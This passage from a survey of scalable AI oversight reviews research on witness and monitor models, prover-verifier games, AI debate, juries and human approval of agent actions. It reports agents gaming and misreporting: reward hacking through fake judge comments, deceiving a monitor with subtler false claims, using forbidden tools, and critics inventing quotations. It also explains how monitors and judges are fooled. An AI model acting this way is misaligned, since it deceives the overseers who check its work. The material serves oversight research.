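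The agent trained with changing rewards also declined often, but it chose fairly well which tasks to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the held-out tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all held-out tasks. It solved fewer LiveCodeBench tasks than the agent trained on rewards of 0 or 1. It also scored lower there on the principal's own values than the untrained model did, partly because the list of values makes a wrong program worth five times as much as an honest refusal if the witness catches it.

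It's less clear that training improved the witness. In another test, the agent could revise its program after seeing the witness's report. These revisions fixed 10 programs and broke 13 when the pair had been trained on changing rewards, and fixed 15 and broke 4 when the pair had been trained on rewards of 0 or 1. The final agent also did best alongside a witness from about a quarter of the way through training. These results matter more than the fall in wrong programs for a principal who depends on the witness's reports after training.

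Each method had only one full training run, so luck may explain some of the differences. None of the eight sets of rewards ever clearly outscored the others in the controller's estimates, which ended between 0.260 and 0.278. If the improvement is real, it seems to come more from varying the rewards than from finding the right ones.

### Reviewing what the witness passes

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a remedy for a witness that stops objecting, though they haven't tested it. The witness reads each answer and flags those it thinks are wrong. A judge, who may be a human, reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the others. If the judge finds a fault that the witness didn't flag, both the agent and the witness can lose points. The random reviews serve much the same purpose as Rahman's secret tests, but use real work instead of planted faults.

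Deterring the agent takes fewer reviews when the witness reads payments before flagging them. The witness in the payment example flags 80% of faulty payments and 5% of sound ones. If the officer reviews every flagged payment and 5% of those the witness passes, the officer sees 81% of the faulty payments but only about 10% of the sound ones. As long as the officer judges them correctly, any penalty gap above 0.37 is enough to outweigh the agent's gain of 0.3.

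If the witness stops flagging, the random reviews still expose one faulty payment in twenty. The principal can then see the problem, but these reviews alone would deter the agent only if the penalty gap were more than 6.

### Training answers to be easy to check

Researchers trained models against their checkers before today's agents existed. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which the agent, called the prover, argues for an answer whether or not it's true, and the witness, called the verifier, tries to decide correctly. In one task, the witness had to determine whether a picture contained a blue plus sign. The agent learned to send the coordinates of the most convincing spot, and the witness learned to look there and answer no if it found no plus sign.

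Whether such a check emerges depends on who moves first. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play and proved that only two guarantee a reliable check at equilibrium. In both, the witness commits to a method of checking before it sees the case and before the agent chooses how to argue. If the agent commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. If the witness sees the case first, it can adopt the right answer for that case and never learn to check evidence. For payments, the witness might commit to the rule "show me the quantity in the delivery record" before any invoice arrives.

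Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried a similar game with models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. They first trained a large model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to follow. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones. They had 45 seconds per solution.

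In the game, the large model played two roles against a witness trained with about a thousandth as much computing power. It earned points for convincing the witness, with correct solutions when it played the "helpful" agent and with wrong ones when it played the "sneaky" agent. Each round began by training the witness on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

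By the end, people could judge the helpful agent's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the agent had gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone. Training against a small model therefore also made solutions easier for humans to check, which the researchers had not assumed would happen. A pilot study suggested that people also found sneaky solutions from later in training harder to catch, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that its design may have been flawed.

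The witness's size seemed to matter. Training became unstable when the witness was a ten-thousandth the size of the agent, measured by computing power. A witness as large as the agent didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky agent could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues tested only one set of fairly easy problems. Training also requires the correct answers, so a company would have to start with payments that someone had already checked by hand.

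Later work has tried to recover the lost accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the agent's job between two models. One solves the problem and is trained only for correctness. The other, a translator, rewrites the solution so that a small witness can check it, and must keep the same final answer. On 1,024 mathematics problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single model trained in roughly the older way scored 22.3%.

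The comparison may make the new design look better than it is, because the single model had no space to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator keeps wrong answers as well as right ones, so the design helps only if someone catches the errors.

Another approach checks results during everyday use instead of during training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes "Self-Proving Models", which must answer a fixed program's questions about each result they produce.

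### One model in both roles

Training a single model to do the work and check it takes fewer resources, but both roles then share the same weights. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains why this is dangerous. The model can raise its score by doing better work or by judging its existing work more leniently, and ordinary training doesn't favor the first. In the paper's experiment, simple training with shared weights led the model to approve almost everything, and its score on a test of following instructions fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

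*CoVerRL* (2026) reports a run that collapsed the other way. The model learned to reject every solution, and its final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. Training the witness on equal numbers of accepted and rejected solutions, along with a different learning method, prevented this. Even when a model learns to check well, its own work may get worse. In *PROVE* (2026), a model trained only on its reviewing and communication became worse at its own tasks because every change to the reviewer also changed the worker.

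Separate weights remove these direct links, but two models trained from the same starting point may still share blind spots. Separate weights also leave open the question of who should score the witness.

### A witness that must quote its evidence

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) gives that job to a third model, which does not change during training. The paper starts from the problem that developers often reward an agent for its final result without looking at how it got there. The witness, called the monitor, reads the full record of the agent's actions. If it accuses the agent of deception, it must name the behavior, quote the evidence and explain how the evidence supports the charge.

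A simple program first checks that the quoted passages appear in the record. The fixed model, which the paper calls the verifier, then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. If it does, the witness gains points and the agent loses points. Only the witness loses points for a false accusation. Under the ideal scoring rule, the witness scores zero for a correct "nothing found" and loses as many points for missing a real deception as for inventing one.

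In the valve example, the witness might quote "340 received" from the delivery record and "delivery complete" from the agent's message to the officer. The referee then only has to decide whether the quotations contradict each other, without investigating the payment again.

Li and colleagues tested the design in three settings. In role-play, the agent had a hidden motive or had made a mistake that only it knew about, and a user then questioned it. In a search task, it had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. In a shopping task, it had forbidden shortcuts. Training for task success alone had already taught the agents to use the forbidden search tool almost every time. These are the results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B:

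| Training | Deception in role-play | Forbidden tool used in search | Search success without it | Shopping success without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 30.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed witness, verdict only | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed witness, quotes evidence | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Trained witness, quotes evidence | 7.2% | 0% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
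| Smaller trained witness | 5.6% | 0% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

Among the other methods, adding general safety training gave the lowest role-play figure, 18.1%. The role-play figures are imprecise, and the margin of error on the 7.2% is nearly 18 points. A language model rated the deception in the role-play, though it agreed with human raters on 93% of a sample.

Averaged over three agents, the design beat the best alternative by 26 percentage points in role-play, 15 in search and 40 in shopping. The shopping gain varied widely between agents: it was 64 points for Qwen3-4B but only 5 for Qwen3-8B, whose fixed witnesses already worked quite well.

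The two fixed witnesses in the table show why the witness should keep learning. With the witness that gave only a verdict, deception fell at first and then rose sharply. The agent had replaced obvious false statements with ones the witness accepted. In one role-play, an agent earning secret commissions claimed that it recommended expensive brands for their quality. In another, an agent admitted the harm it had done but presented a deliberate act as an accident. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also warns that penalizing an agent through a monitor can suppress cheating but may teach the agent to evade the monitor.

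### When the referee is wrong

The arrangement now depends on the referee, but Li and colleagues prove that it can tolerate some referee errors. Suppose a correct accusation should earn 1 point, a correct "nothing found" 0, and any incorrect report −1. A correct report then beats an incorrect one by at least 1 point. If the referee's average score for each report is off by less than half a point, correct reports still score higher on average, so the witness's best strategy is still to be truthful. The penalties must also remain large enough to outweigh whatever the agent gains by deception.

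When a referee wrongly rejects a valid accusation, it gives −1 instead of 1, an error of two points. If it makes this mistake a quarter of the time, its average is off by half a point. The same threshold applies to approving false accusations.

Li and colleagues tested weaker referees on the search task, and the results fit this limit well:

| Referee | Valid accusations rejected | False accusations approved | Forbidden tool used |
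|---|---|---|---|
| Full design, Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Full design, Gemma3-4B | 24.3% | 6.9% | 0.45% |
| No check that quotations are real | 2.5% | 50.6% | 99.86% |
| No reasoning before the verdict | 87.1% | 0% | 99.99% |

Without the check on quotations, the witness could earn points with invented evidence. The agent then lost points whether or not it had cheated, so it had little reason to stop. It also had little reason to stop when the referee rejected nearly every valid accusation, because it almost never lost points for cheating. The design failed without the plain text search that confirms quotations, which is probably the part of the system that takes the least compute.

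These are average error rates, but the proof requires the limit to hold for every possible report. A referee that is right 91% of the time might be wrong every time about one kind of deception. For example, it might always accept "the rest of the order is on its way" as an innocent explanation for a short delivery. Since the agent would gain by using this explanation and the witness would lose points for challenging it, training would push the agent to use it more and the witness to challenge it less. The company could look for such cases by having a person check a sample of the referee's decisions, including some "nothing found" reports.

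The referee also can't confirm evidence that isn't in the log. If the agent can act without leaving a trace there, the witness has no evidence of that action to quote.

### What "incentive" means for a model

Agarwal and colleagues define an agent as having an incentive toward a behavior only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely. This definition lets them apply economics to a model that has no wages to spend and no job to lose. The model doesn't have to want anything or think about its rewards.

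Under this definition, economic conclusions still hold if they depend only on which behavior scores higher. If staying silent scores at least as well as reporting a fault, training can produce a silent witness, as the default rewards did. A witness also has no reason to stick to the evidence if invented accusations score as well as true ones. The paradox of penalties still holds as a tendency, because the witness gains less by looking for faults when the agent commits fewer of them. But the exact rates of 60% and 30% depend on each player settling on its best reply to the other, which two models in training may never do.

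Questions about pay mostly disappear when the agent and witness are models in training. The training method that Agarwal and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same task, so adding ten points to every attempt changes nothing. A model also can't turn down the job because the reward is too low. Rahman's restaurant owner had to run more tests if she couldn't afford large prizes, but a developer can award a hundred points as easily as one. The accuracy of whoever awards the points still limits how large rewards should be, because a mistaken verdict does more damage when the reward is large.

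Threats, on the other hand, are much less effective in training, because a penalty usually affects an agent only after it has committed a fault and the witness has caught it. If 1% of answers are faulty and the witness audits 30% of all answers, only three answers in a thousand lead to a penalty. A rare but expensive fault might never occur during training. To address this, the developer can include more situations that tempt the agent, such as short deliveries with invoices for the full amount.

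Once training ends, the agent's weights are fixed, so heavier penalties or more audits won't make it more careful unless the developer retrains it.

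## Does hearing two opposing AIs help a human judge?

A witness can argue with the agent as well as report on it. An opposing witness is assigned to argue against the agent's answer. In AI debate, the human principal normally judges the argument, though some experiments use a weaker AI as the judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate on questions too hard for people to answer directly. Two AIs each state an answer and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one AI's win is the other's loss. After training, the AI can answer without a debate.

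In the payment example, the agent might propose to pay for 400 valves. The opposing witness quotes a delivery record for 340. The agent replies that a second truck brought the other 60 and quotes that truck's record. The witness points out that the second record belongs to a different order. The finance officer only has to compare two order numbers instead of reading the whole file.

The agent looked wrong after the witness's first statement and correct after its own reply, so an impatient officer could easily have decided too soon. Irving and colleagues therefore let a debate run until one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. A debater that switches to a new claim halfway loses, so the exchange follows a single line of argument. That line still gives the judge evidence about the rest of the case, because a capable opponent would have attacked a weaker point if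 there had been one.

The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as a question for experiments, since it may hold for some judges and subjects but not others.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Arithmetic gives a precise example of how a debate narrows a dispute. Suppose an agent claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100 (there are 25), and the judge has no time to count them. The agent must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opposing witness picks a half with a wrong count. The agent then has to split that half the same way, and so on.

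| Range in dispute | Agent's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 75–87 | 3 | 2 |
| 82–87 | 2 | 1 |
| 85–87 | 1 | 0 |
| 87 | 1 | 0 |

At each step, the judge checks that the counts for the two halves add up to the total, and at the end checks whether 87 is prime. It isn't, because 3 × 29 = 87. A dispute about the first billion numbers would take only about 30 halvings. An agent that says 25 at the start can't lose, because it can truthfully defend every later count.

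Irving and colleagues generalize this into a theorem by replacing the human with an efficient program, H. A judge working alone can answer only questions it can compute quickly. With one AI to advise it, the judge can also answer questions that have a short proof it can check. In a debate about question q, the agent can always win if

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

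Here x₀ is the agent's opening statement, x₁ the witness's reply, x₂ the agent's next statement, and so on. Every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with moderate memory, can take this form. So perfect play in a debate settles any question in PSPACE, provided the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never misjudges the last small claim. The evidence they reveal must also be genuine. Two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody can show the coin. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In their own, much smaller experiment, two debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier, and its accuracy rose from 59.4%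 to 88.9%.

Unlimited computing power matters even in the example with primes, because the opposing witness has to know the true count to pick the half with the false one, and no computer could calculate it for very large ranges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially more. But the debaters must then write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check, so debate saves much less work.

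### When nobody can find the flaw

An agent can exploit a witness's limits by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose the agent claims that a number is prime when it's the product of two very large primes. The witness can quickly test the number and find that the claim is false. The agent then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The witness knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, it would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the witness guesses, it will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

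This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020 after experiments in which people debated physics puzzles. (A judge could run the quick test on the number too. In most disputes there is no such test, and the witness has only a well-founded suspicion.)

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the witness estimate probabilities instead of choosing a claim to attack. For simplicity, suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false. The witness can say that the number is almost certainly not prime and give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The agent must then pick one claim and say whether the witness's figure is too high or too low.

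If the agent doesn't know where the flaw is either, it gains nothing on average. Suppose it picks a claim at random and says 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and the agent earns 0.1, the difference between 90% and 100%. The tenth time the claim is false and the agent loses 0.9. So the witness can defeat a confusing argument without finding the mistake. A code reviewer does something similar by saying "I can't find a bug, but I doubt this part works" and asking the programmer for more tests.

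An honest agent could face the same doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest agent wins only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number.

In one of their examples, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors are related. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000, so a 0.1% doubt about each step could leave no confidence in its conclusion. The witness can defeat such a proof even if it's correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues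 accept this because the method can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one.

The method also requires a lot of computation. In their proof, the bound on the witness's computation grows about eightfold with each extra part into which the agent may split a claim. The original definition of stability also caused an error in the main theorem, which they corrected in the July 2026 version. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou were the first to train language models in the full protocol, on questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

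### Three experiments with human judges

Experiments with people usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The researchers assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and divided them among five arrangements, including debate and consultancy. Each person saw two statements about a technology, such as supersonic aircraft or 3D-printed organs, and chose the one they thought was true. They then read the AIs' arguments and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

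In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people have firm opinions. They selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who together judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued from reference material the researchers supplied, and the judges could ask it questions. (This is not the Rahman who proposed secret tests.)

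Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a simpler arrangement on 192 people. Each person answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question an early GPT model and knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

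| Questions | Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| New technologies | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Law, medicine, Lojban | Both sides' arguments, then chat | 55% (both groups) | 73% |
| Law, medicine, Lojban | Chat only | 55% (both groups) | 69% |
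| Law, medicine, Lojban | Model's own answer | – | 75% |

The increase from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but the debate group began well below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of the increase may come from people who guessed badly the first time and guessed again. The consultancy group started ten points higher. With around 100 people in each group, the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues asked another group about a related fact that the debate hadn't covered, 58.4% answered correctly, which is almost the same as the debate group's final score but not significantly better than guessing.

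The study by Rahman and colleagues gives stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy, with a ten-point difference between groups that started at about the same level. In the third experiment, reading both sides' arguments brought no significant gain overall. The two groups together scored 71%, significantly worse than the model's score on its own.

### Why the results differ

Consultancy is an easy opponent to beat. Anyone who trusts a consultant that is wrong half the time will be wrong half the time, and most people do trust it to some extent. From the detailed figures that Rahman and colleagues give, the judges were right in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If the consultant had been right more often, the judges would have been too:

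judges' accuracy = 0.84 × c + 0.37 × (1 − c)

where c is the share of cases in which the consultant is right. This reaches debate's 70.1% when c is about 70%. A judge who simply believed that consultant every time would do equally well, without reading any arguments. This assumes that people would treat a more reliable consultant in the same way, but it shows how much the benefit of debate depends on how often the agent is wrong.

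Recchia and colleagues made the harder comparison, with a model that gave its own answer and was right 75% of the time. Someone who copied its answers would have been more accurate than both groups. But copying catches none of the agent's mistakes, and a witness is there to catch them. On the questions that the model got wrong, people who had read both sides' arguments were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If a wrong payment costs much more than a delayed one, an officer might reasonably accept a few more needless refusals in exchange for catching more mistakes.

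Debate also helps more when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which introduced consultancy as a comparison, human debaters quoted passages from a text that the judge couldn't read in full. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI debaters had read a science-fiction story, and judges answered questions about it without reading it. Debate beat consultancy in both studies. Much of its advantage in such experiments disappears once judges can see the text, which suggests that the debaters mainly helped by finding the right passage.

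The COVID-19 debaters likewise had sources to cite, and the people judging new technologies knew little about them. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the arguments for both answers came from a model that was often mistaken about the law or Lojban and had no documents to quote. For the valves, this suggests giving the opposing witness access to the delivery records, because a witness that can only say "suppliers sometimes send less than they bill for" adds little to what the officer already knows.

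The third difference is what the judges believed beforehand. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that fits an existing belief, and automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine is right. People who know the AI's answer are exposed to both. Recchia and colleagues' participants could ask the model for its answer, whereas a judge watching two copies of the same model argue opposite sides doesn't learn which answer the model would give. A finance officer is more like Recchia's participants, because the officer knows what the agent proposed. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

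Rahman and colleagues found that judges with mainstream views gained the most from hearing a debate instead of a consultant. Their final scores were 71% with debate and 56% with a consultant. Skeptics scored 69% and 64%, a difference that could be chance. When judges were right and the consultant argued against them, 60% of mainstream judges changed to the wrong answer, compared with 39% of skeptics. An opposing witness might help mainstream judges mainly by giving them reasons to keep a correct opinion.

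### Can an AI replace the human judge?

A company with thousands of disputed payments can't have a person judge every debate, so it may want an AI to do it. Carro and colleagues ran the same debates about new technologies with AI judges, without giving the judges any particular beliefs.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
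| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, are statistically significant, though the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 just missed significance. After the debate, all but the smallest of these models did much better than the human judges, who reached 57.6%. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debate could add little. Their high scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would judge disputes over facts they have never seen, such as what came off a truck this morning.

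Debate also did little to correct a mistaken AI judge. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to judge from a false general belief, it chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Under the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 4% to 20%. An AI that is acting out a belief may not behave like one that holds it, because it had to balance acting out the belief against an instruction to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

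*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more useful way to predict whether an AI judge will benefit from hearing two opposing AIs. It tests five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the agent's answer, and an opposing witness could agree with the answer or dispute it. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the agent argues for the answer it chose.

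Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two combinations.

In the successful combinations, the opposing witness was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the witness's objections against the problem. In the unsuccessful ones, the witness was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had an objection to read. Instead, it summarized what the witness had said and treated that as decisive. A later paper by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and finds gains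 only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Because there were so few combinations, and the successful ones included the most capable models, it's hard to say whether the witness's advantage and the judge's checking matter in themselves or just come with ability.

Before a company lets an AI judge new payments, it could test both conditions on old payments whose outcomes it knows. It may not need a full debate, because one objection from the witness was enough for the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference to those judges.

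### Debate as training

The original proposal was to use debate for training, where the judge's verdicts shape what the agent learns. That gives both debaters a reason to look for the judge's weaknesses. For years, attempts to train debaters failed to make judges significantly more accurate, until *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) succeeded on reading questions.

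Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate keeps an agent from learning to fool its judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge scores the agent's answers. Reward hacking means exploiting mistakes in those scores. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the agent and the opposing witness on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model that did not change during training, and it voted eight times on whether the agent's answer was right. If six of the eight votes favored the agent, the agent earned 0.75 and the witness earned 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

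Without an opponent, the agent's accuracy improved early in training and then fell, while its scores kept rising. It had learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's or a critic's. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them later. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With an opponent, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the agent's answers peaked at 74.7% accuracy and stayed at about that level. The peak was 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

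The opposing witness earned points only when the judge ruled against the agent, so by late in training it rarely conceded anything, although some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps that the agent really had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. A word limit is a crude restriction because some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

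A weaker judge made this worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its verdicts to 50 words, the witness began to invent quotations from the agent's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the agent reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the normal judge's level. A plain text search, like the one Li and colleagues used to confirm quotations, would presumably catch the invented quotations with less computation.

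Debaters did more harm in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues. According to Kenton and colleagues, the agent's answers became more accurate, but the opposing witness learned to sway the judge with baseless objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. The agent could already solve most of them, so the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave it something to learn.

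In both experiments, training improved the agent's answers without producing an honest opponent. A company might use an agent trained by debate, but the critic from the same training might not make a good witness for the finance officer. Both experiments also used mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Persuasive nonsense may be harder to spot on questions of judgment, where developers most need a method like this.

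### Juries

If a judge repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, a debater can learn to exploit it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, identifies such errors as a weak point of debate. Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that juries could help, provided that the jurors differ enough that a trick that works on one fails on others. Jurors who make the same mistakes would add little, as would witnesses with correlated errors.

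Carro and colleagues combined their participants' answers into group votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the best result for any arrangement with human judges. Most of the improvement came from the debate, since individuals in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading one, and weighted voting added about four points.

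Of the people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate, 74% were right. The officer could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for a recount at the warehouse, though a threshold of 85 would have left only 28% of the verdicts to act on.

Letting the human jurors talk to each other afterwards barely changed their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The AI jurors sat in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that gave some copies a true general belief and others a false one. Forcing these panels to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, outnumbered jurors who were right gave up their answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered jurors who were wrong corrected theirs 18% of the time. Yet before the discussion, the outnumbered jurors who were right had been more confident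 on average than those who were wrong.

Mixed panels of models from three companies showed the opposite pattern. In panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Jurors in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the gain may not come from mixing models. Going from three jurors to seven had no significant effect in any arrangement.

Voudouris and colleagues' main worry remains untested, because the researchers chose the statements that the debaters defended in these experiments. A debater trained to win could look for claims that fool a whole jury. Until someone tests juries against such a debater, the safest course for a company is probably to have its jurors record their votes and confidence before they discuss a payment, which takes almost no effort.

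## When does human approval catch errors, and when is it a formality?

Unlike the judge of a debate, who settles one disputed question, a finance officer who approves an agent's payments makes thousands of decisions, and most of the payments are sound. Approval means letting one particular action proceed, rather than giving the agent a general permission, and a person can approve an action without checking it.

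Human reviewers also miss errors when no AI agent is involved. In the United States, a debt collector can ask the court for a default judgment if the person it sues doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, court staff have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 92 requests that the court had granted and found six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment.

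### When the agent should ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models approval as a game in which the agent and the human choose at the same time. The agent proposes an action and either plays (goes ahead) or asks. The human either trusts the agent or oversees it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Action goes ahead | Action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Action goes ahead | Human allows, replaces or stops it |

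In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can't override an agent that acts without asking. They chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is too expensive or impossible, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

Their main result is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing at some step, the human can't lose by it. The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the game has a "potential", a common quantity P that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own total when that player changes its behavior. The totals then split into two parts:

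agent's total = P + A

human's total = P + H

The agent can't affect A, and the human can't affect H. If the agent gains by playing, P must have risen, so the human gains too unless H falls by more than P rises. The second assumption, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that H never falls when the agent stops asking, meaning the human gets no separate benefit from being consulted.

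The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, but the result is then trivial, because any gain for one is a gain for the other. An agent that earns a private bonus for every payment it completes doesn't meet the assumptions. For such cases, Overman and Bayati prove a weaker result: if each side's private interest is worth at most κ per step, the human loses at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, the value in one of their experiments, the limit is 400κ, so even a small private interest could in theory do a lot of harm.

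A more useful result has been proved for the case where the agent and the human have identical rewards. Suppose each unsafe action, each request and each act of oversight carries a penalty. If the two can work together safely at all, they can do so with the least possible asking and overseeing, and neither can then reduce the penalty by safely changing only its own behavior. But someone has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe.

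In a small test, an agent crossed a grid where lava had appeared since it was first trained. When the agent asked and the human oversaw, the software made a random move that avoided the lava. After the pair trained, they intervened on about 28% of steps and the agent never touched lava. A second test used 144 office and household tasks, such as placing a first cryptocurrency trade for a user who hadn't said how much to buy. Language models played both the agent and the human. The researchers built the tasks so that asking and overseeing at a risky step always prevented harm. The test shows that two models can learn when to consult each other, but not that a person would notice the problem when asked.

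### How a witness could change who asks

Suppose a faulty payment loses the company $500 on average and a review takes $20 of the officer's time. If the officer always spots a fault, the agent should ask for a review whenever the chance of a fault is above 4%. If 10% of payments are faulty and there is no witness, it should ask about every payment. The payment witness misses 20% of faults and flags 5% of sound payments, so the chance of a fault is 2.3% after a pass and 64% after a flag. With this witness, the officer needs to review only the 1,250 flagged payments out of 10,000.

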